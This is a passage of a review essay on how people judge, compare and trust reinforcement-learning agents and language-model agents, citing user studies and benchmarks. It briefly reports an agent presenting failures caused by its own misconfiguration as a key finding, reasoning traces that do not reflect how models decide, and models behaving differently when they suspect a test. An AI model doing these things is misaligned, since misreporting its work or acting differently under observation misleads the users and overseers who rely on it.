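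The second study tested three agents with different goals driving on a simulated highway. All of them learned to avoid collisions. One also received rewards for speed and for keeping far behind the car in front, another for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and the third for speed and staying in the right-hand lane. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary and said which of two agents showed a particular trait more strongly.

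Disagreement videos were significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for only one of the two pairs (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to be misleading. All the clips of the agent that kept its distance showed the car in the right-hand lane, which the other agent preferred. On one question about the other pair, people did worse with the disagreement videos, though this could be chance (p = 0.187). In those videos, the agent that was supposed to keep far behind other cars was in an empty lane, where it could drive fast, and viewers apparently took the speed for carelessness.

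The evidence that the method helps is therefore strong when agents differ in skill but weak when they differ in goals. The way the score cancels out may be one reason, since the highway videos used the same score.

### Separating preference from ability

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, criticised an early version of DISAGREEMENTS for treating all differences as differences in ability. They proposed a filter that keeps a disagreement only if it meets three conditions:

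- Both agents strongly prefer their own action.
- Both agents' estimates of the state in which they disagree are about equal.
- After a few steps apart, each agent's estimate of *its own* end state is about as high as the other's.

The last condition reverses the result in the invented example. When the agents have different goals, each assigns its own end state a value of 0.8, so the filter keeps the disagreement. When one agent is better, the values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the filter discards the disagreement.

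The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane next to another car. A cautious agent slows down and merges behind the other car, while an agent with a large enough reward for progress speeds up and merges in front. When they compared the cautious agent with the agent with the largest reward for progress, 927 of 2,756 disagreements passed the filter. No disagreements passed when they compared two agents with the same training, or a trained agent with a poorly trained one.

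Each of those comparisons still produced between 1,843 and 3,000 disagreements. Even two agents with the same reward function and the same amount of training can often choose different actions, so a disagreement alone doesn't indicate that their goals differ.

The filter's output is much less useful to a passenger than a video. The passenger wants to know that this car merges behind others, but the output is a list of preferences, such as one agent preferring states in which the car's position, heading and speed have smaller values and its steering angle a larger one. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations with users. Their filter could instead select the disagreements to show in a video, which might fix the main weakness of DISAGREEMENTS.

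### Contrasts can be harder to follow

The earlier *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposed comparing policies by their likely consequences. In its study, 82 participants preferred explanations that covered a whole strategy and gave plenty of information. However, the experiments on reward forecasts and food photos showed that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them.

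Contrastive explanations did less well in a test of people's performance. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to use a decision tree to predict an agent's moves in a maze. The complete tree gave the agent's action in every state. The contrastive tree gave the action only where it differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised, and otherwise referred them to that policy.

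People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the contrastive tree was larger. Even when the contrastive tree had only about half as many endpoints, it offered no significant advantage. Accuracy did not differ significantly either. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who could read these trees fairly well.

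The maze result is compatible with the Frogger result. The maze participants had to predict one agent while keeping the other policy in mind, whereas a disagreement video shows both actions and what follows from them. But the maze result suggests that a list of differences can't replace a description of the agent itself, for instance if the user will later have to work alongside it.

### Did the update help?

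People may also have to choose between an old and a new version of the same agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this choice with 280 people, who corrected an agent's mistakes and then judged whether the resulting update had helped.

The agent moved through a small grid world. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants saw this scoring rule, passed a quiz and played three practice games. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent play on one board and gave the action they would have preferred wherever they disagreed with it. After each round, the program updated the agent by choosing, from six policies trained in advance with different preferences, the one that matched the most corrections so far.

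This update could make the agent worse, and the researchers told participants so. Three of the four groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to adopt the update. The groups differed in the board they saw:

- The same-board group saw the board on which they had just corrected the agent.
- The random-board group saw one of 18 boards, drawn at random.
- The largest-difference group saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.
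- The fourth group saw no demonstration and made no choice, because the program adopted every update automatically.

The researchers scored each choice in two ways. A choice was correct *across boards* if the chosen policy had the higher average score over all 18 boards, and *locally* correct if that policy did better on that round's board.

| Type of update | How the choice was scored | Same board | Largest difference | p-value |
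|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Across boards | 42.0% | 72.7% | 0.0002 |
| Helpful | Locally | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.004 |

People who saw the same board again misjudged harmful updates 58% of the time. They had just corrected the agent on that board, so an update was most likely to look like an improvement there. They made better local judgments about helpful updates than the other group did, but the two groups' local judgments about harmful updates did not reliably differ.

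The largest-difference group caught more harmful updates and was also slightly better at judging helpful updates across boards. It therefore seems to have told good updates from bad ones rather than simply rejecting more updates of every kind.

Overall, the largest-difference group judged updates across boards significantly better than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). They also did better than automatic adoption, which was right 65% of the time. Solomon and colleagues count judgments instead of people in these tests, and one person could contribute up to five, so the p-values are probably too small. This matters less for the result on harmful updates, because its test statistic fits 56 correct judgments out of 77 in the largest-difference group and 29 out of 69 in the same-board group, which is roughly one judgment per person.

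People who saw the same board were more likely to agree that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 compared with 4.55, p = 0.042). They were probably right, but they could not tell from the demonstrations whether the agent had improved elsewhere.

### Whether to let the agent play

After the last round, participants decided whether their agent or they themselves would play the next game, with a bonus that depended on the score. The largest-difference group delegated most often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the random-board group:

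| Largest-difference group compared with | Difference in delegation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Random board | about 16 percentage points | 0.02 |
| Same board | about 13 percentage points | 0.068 |
| No demonstration | about 12 percentage points | 0.078 |

The percentage points follow from the test statistics. The tests were one-tailed, and even the p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons.

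There is some reason to think the increased delegation was appropriate, although more delegation is not necessarily better. The largest-difference group ended up with agents that averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 in the group without demonstrations (p < 0.0001). It was also the only group in which people who delegated had better agents than people who did not (p = 0.006).

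This is what calibrated trust should look like, but two things weaken the evidence. Finding a significant difference in one group but not in the others does not show that the groups differ from each other. The analysis also leaves out how well participants would have played without the agent, which they would need to weigh when deciding whether to delegate. Participants generally rated their agent as less skilled than themselves.

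### Seeing the results of a strategy

The participants in the Ms. Pacman study may have chosen badly because they didn't know how many points each strategy would score. A demonstration of a whole game can show this. In the grid world, a viewer who knows the scoring rule can watch one agent collect a blue ball while the other walks into lava, and doesn't have to predict which strategy will score more.

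Participants had to see a board on which the difference between the agents was clear, as well as the results. The random-board and same-board groups also saw the results, so results alone were not enough.

The Frogger clips showed only the five steps after a disagreement. In Ms. Pacman, a clip of this length could show one agent chasing a blue ghost while the other runs away, but not how much longer the second agent survives. Someone choosing an agent for survival would still have to work that out. Neither Amitai and Amir nor Solomon and colleagues asked people to choose different agents for different tasks, so it remains untested whether showing how agents differ helps with that choice.

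### When the largest difference is misleading

The board with the largest difference is by definition unusual. Suppose an update gains 1 point on 17 of the 18 boards and loses 12 points on the last one. On average, it improves the score by (17 − 12) / 18, or about 0.28 points. The demonstration would show the board where it loses 12 points, and most viewers would reject an update that helps on almost every board.

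Rejecting it might still be sensible for someone who cares more about avoiding a disaster than about average performance, but the demonstration doesn't show how rare the disaster is. The problem also limits how accurate people can be, because a viewer who reads the chosen board correctly will give the wrong answer whenever that board favours the policy that is worse on average.

Even when the demonstration favours the better agent, it can make a small advantage look large. This is harmless if the user must pick one of the two and they are otherwise equal. It could lead to a poor choice if the better agent is slower or more expensive, or if the user has to learn to work with it.

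Viewing agents side by side may add to the exaggeration. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, note that people often compare options when they choose but experience only one afterwards, which can lead to bad predictions and choices. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists one later test of this idea, from 2021, with mixed results. People who compared scenarios side by side overestimated how much happier they would be if they sold 160 copies of a book instead of 80, but they did not overestimate the effect of differences in kind. Nobody has tested this with agents, but if the same pattern holds, side-by-side videos would exaggerate a difference in speed more than a difference between hunting ghosts and avoiding them.

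A simple remedy would be to show a typical board next to the extreme one and state the average difference.

### Why not let the system rank the agents?

To find the board with the largest difference, a program has to calculate both policies' scores on every candidate board. It can then average these scores to determine which policy is better. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, a program that did this for the 18 boards would have been right every time, while people shown the most helpful demonstration misjudged 27% of harmful updates. A system that has the scoring rule should normally use it to rank the agents, or at least tell the user the result.

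The same is true whenever the user can name a measurable goal. Someone who wants a Ms. Pacman agent that survives as long as possible can look up each agent's average number of steps.

The objection is weaker when the user's preferences aren't written into the system. In the study, the scoring rule represented those preferences so that the researchers could check people's answers. Real users correct an agent partly because nobody has written their preferences down. DISAGREEMENTS would still work here because it needs only the agents' Q-values, and the user can judge which behaviour is better.

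Suppose the system can measure what each agent does but does not know how much the user cares about each result. If the score is a weighted sum, the difference between agents A and B is

$$V_A - V_B = \sum_k w_k \,\bigl(f_k^A - f_k^B\bigr)$$

where $f_k$ is how often result $k$ occurs per game and $w_k$ is its value to the user. Say agent A collects 0.5 more blue balls per game than agent B but steps into lava 0.6 times more often. With the study's weights, A is better by 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.2 points. For a user who would subtract 4 points for lava instead of 3, B is better by 0.4 points. The system can calculate that the ranking changes at a penalty of about 3.3, but only the user can say which side of that line they are on. A clip of both agents near lava could help them decide.

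A system can also try to learn the weights from a person's choices. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) did this for decisions about heart transplants. Its scoring rule for each participant matched 75.8% of their answers to 10 further questions, with no allowance for near-ties. That is useful for narrowing down the options, but it would be risky to make the final choice this way without asking the person.

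Preferences can also change after the system has learned them. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when energy is short. If the system has access to the battery level and the user's rule for switching, it can switch by itself. Otherwise, the user has to notice that a different agent would now fit better.

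When people want different things, a ranking of agents has to favour some people over others. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that combining several goals into a single score settles the trade-offs in advance and shifts responsibility for them from the people affected to the developer. A system could instead remove any agent that is worse than another on every goal and show how the rest differ, so that the people affected make the final choice.

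## Do these findings hold for agents built on language models?

Most of the agents discussed so far learned a single game or driving task by trial and error. Many people now use agents in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, chooses each action. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent may search the web, book a flight, or write and run code.

HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars and DISAGREEMENTS all rely on Q-values, which a language model doesn't normally produce. Unlike the Ms. Pacman agents, however, a language model can explain itself in writing. Its tasks are also more open-ended. A research report has no score as a game does, and the person who asked for it may lack the time or knowledge to check it.

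*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own work, including a pilot experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A reader who didn't know about the limit would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

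### A language model can defend either answer

The written explanation that comes with an answer usually gives reasons why the answer is right, but doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this to prepare their experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. For each question, they asked ChatGPT why the correct answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph both times.

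Many models also write a *reasoning trace*, a long passage of intermediate text, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research showing that models don't always follow their traces, and that a correct trace and a correct answer are only loosely related. A trace may therefore not be an accurate record of the model's thinking, even though it looks like one. Users of the best-known commercial models usually see what appears to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself.

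Reward bars displayed the numbers behind an agent's choice, even though those numbers could be wrong about its future. A language model's written explanation isn't guaranteed to show what produced its answer. It can still be useful if it contains facts that help the user judge the answer, so the question is whether it makes people more likely to accept correct answers in particular, or any answer, right or wrong.

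### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people and 12 two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right four times and wrong four times. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

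| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong advice. People who saw only the answer did worse than a coin toss because most people get these questions wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what they already believed.

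Explanations made people agree with Theta more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, much as explanation X did in the invented example. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants would have asked one when they saw no explanation, compared with 27.6% when they saw one.

Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with correct answers and lowering agreement with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). A minority who checked the sources may account for much of the improvement. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, but 45 wrote that they had rejected an answer when it conflicted with its sources. Kim and colleagues found that all of the links led to real, relevant pages, most of which seemed accurate. Unreliable links might have made people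 trust wrong answers more.

When people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. The explanation seems to have undone most of the benefit of the sources.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes" but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't (p = 0.002). The contradictions were unplanned and occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

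### Reasoning traces and arguments against the answer

The false-trust study, from May 2026, compared more kinds of explanation on harder problems. High-school graduates judged whether an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems were correct. The problems came from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, so participants could follow some of the reasoning but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

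Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation, which was the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
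| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the paper's results, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted far more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. They judged as accurately as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. The paper nevertheless concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. Its figures don't support this conclusion for traces.

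The paper also defines *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% in the group that saw only answers and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four, so by this measure every kind of explanation helped a little. The paper attributes the answer-only group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but all five groups came from the same population.

Each of these small groups made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even the largest difference in that column, 11 points, could be due to chance. The increase in accepted correct answers with a trace is somewhat more certain, but less so than it looks, because each person contributed four of those judgments.

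Whether a trace or a two-sided argument is better also depends on how often the AI is right. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, and people accept correct answers at a rate $A_c$ and wrong ones at a rate $A_w$, then

$$\text{share of correct judgments} = p\,A_c + (1-p)(1-A_w)$$

With $p = 0.5$, as in the study, people judge about equally well with either format. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge correctly 72% of the time with a trace and 66% with arguments on both sides. If it were right only 20% of the time, they would judge correctly 52% of the time with a trace and 56% with arguments on both sides. People would presumably accept more answers from an AI that was nearly always right, and this would help them, because someone who accepted every answer from the 90% model would be correct 90% of the time, more often than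 either group.

Kim and colleagues provide the stronger evidence, because their study was larger and they registered their analysis in advance. Both results may be correct. A participant who remembers some school physics might spot a mistake in a worked solution, but most readers can't check a paragraph about an unfamiliar fact.

### Reviewing an agent's plan

In both of those experiments, the AI only answered questions. An agent that acts can do damage before anyone has judged its answer, so developers often let users approve a plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit-card bill and booking flights.

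The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest only watched. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the result.

The researchers counted trust in a plan as calibrated if people trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. The scores were between 0.75 and 0.97 for the three tasks with flawless plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 for the three with flawed ones. This looks as if people were good at judging good plans and bad at judging bad ones, but they would get almost the same scores if they trusted nearly everything. The group that only watched shows this most clearly, because everyone in it saw the same plans:

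| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | Flawless | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Flawless | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Flawless | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a flawless one, so the resolution of their trust, in Lee and See's terms, was close to zero.

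The table also shows a weakness in the measure, which judges trust by the quality of the plan and not by the outcome. The plan for the trip to Japan was flawless, so anyone who trusted it counted as calibrated, but the agent then usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who trusted the flawed credit-card plan counted as miscalibrated, although the payment usually went through. Even users who read a plan correctly can only partly predict from it what the agent will do.

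Seeing the result helped somewhat. In the currency task, the user wanted to make two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Trust fell from 89% for the plan to 52% for the result, so about half of the group still trusted an outcome that was always wrong. More than half also trusted a wrong itinerary for Japan.

Letting people intervene did not make their trust significantly better calibrated in any task, and for the alarm, those who could edit the plan were worse calibrated. It had mixed effects on the outcome:

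- People who could correct each action got the Japan trip right 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for people who couldn't.
- People who could edit the currency plan succeeded 10% to 13% of the time, up from zero.
- People who could edit the alarm plan, which was already flawless, succeeded only 75% to 82% of the time, down from 89% to 95%.

Intervening was also more demanding. He et al. therefore suggest adapting the user's involvement to the task and the person. That is sensible, but someone would have to know in advance which tasks the agent will get wrong.

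The agent used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time of the study, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. The way people judged its plans is more likely to apply to current agents. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but a user who trusts nearly every plan will miss most of those that remain.

### Less trust, same reliance

A more detailed check on an AI's claims can change people's opinion of the AI without changing how they act. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps researchers ask a language model about scientific papers. It splits the model's answer and the papers into claims, then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out.

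Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this system and once with ordinary source citations. They trusted the model significantly less with this system, but they didn't change its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of editing under time pressure. Some participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the interface cluttered.

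The amount of editing is an imperfect measure, since leaving a correct sentence alone is appropriate reliance. The study had 26 participants, so it could also have missed a modest change.

People's accounts of everyday use are also mixed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers from ChatGPT. Of these, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". That is a reasonable way to decide when to check an answer, but it isn't calibrated trust, because ChatGPT doesn't become more accurate when mistakes matter less.

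### Which results carry over?

People's opinions of explanations are as unreliable for agents built on language models as they were for game-playing agents. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was correct and 5.51 if it was wrong.

Participants in the false-trust study rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a different model had written those arguments after the AI answered. People who found a trace helpful judged the answer correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for people who found it unhelpful, so an unconvincing trace was apparently a useful warning.

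In the PaperTrail study, trust changed without a clear change in reliance, the opposite of what happened in the highway study with critical states.

Showing people evidence about results again seems to help more than explaining the decision. Sources helped people reject wrong answers, and seeing what the agent had done made people more sceptical of the failed currency exchange. But showing a source is only loosely comparable to showing a game-playing agent in action, because a source supports a single answer and users can learn little from it about how the agent will handle the next task.

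These four experiments did not test the central result from Ms. Pacman, that people can understand agents better without choosing better between them. Participants were not asked what an agent was pursuing or which of two agents they would use. So the experiments also can't show whether contrasting demonstrations, which helped people find the stronger Frogger player, would help someone choose a coding agent.

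### Choosing between language-model agents

Choosing between agents matters in practice because the leading ones are close overall but differ by task. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Anyone with similar tasks has to decide whether to delegate them at all, as well as which agent to use.

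Scores for separate fields are more informative than the index. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the results of the previous versions:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in maths. As with the Ms. Pacman agents, the ranking reverses with the task. A programmer who went by the overall index would pick the model that scored lower on programming. On Epoch's work tasks, the two models each met 65% of the criteria on average.

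Describing an agent's strengths by field, as in "good at charts," can still be too broad, because the agent may do some tasks in that field well and others badly. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 made basic charts so reliably that the researchers dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it, but it made a cluttered graphic when they asked it to follow Epoch's style from examples.

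Developers also publish short descriptions of their models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra "for your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. This helps people choose between the two models, but it could mislead someone whose hardest project is software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, and it described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

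Price complicates the choice because the most capable agent is not always the most suitable one. Suppose agent A costs $4 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while agent B costs $1 and succeeds 70% of the time. If $L$ is the cost of a failure, the expected cost per task is

$$\text{A: } 4 + 0.2L \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 1 + 0.3L$$

B is cheaper if a failure costs less than $30, and A is cheaper if it costs more. A published score can provide the success rates, at least roughly, but only the user knows $L$, the cost of a failure. That cost is small if they will notice a mistake and can fix it in a few minutes, but it may be very large if the mistake ends up in a report that nobody checks.

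Users can also give both agents the same task from their own work and compare the results. This is the nearest equivalent to showing two game-playing agents in the same state, and it is easier to arrange, since anyone can paste a request into two programs. The results are directly relevant to the user's work, but a few trials are weak evidence. If one agent succeeds 70% of the time and the other 60%, and each attempts 10 tasks, the worse agent will complete more tasks about 24% of the time and the two will tie about 17% of the time.

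The comparison also works only if the user can recognise a good result. Someone comparing GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment with a more careful one might well have preferred the pilot for its striking but false finding. The trial is fairer if it uses tasks to which the user already knows the answer, or code that the user can run. Recent models' output also often includes suspicions that they are being tested, so an agent may behave differently in a trial than in use.
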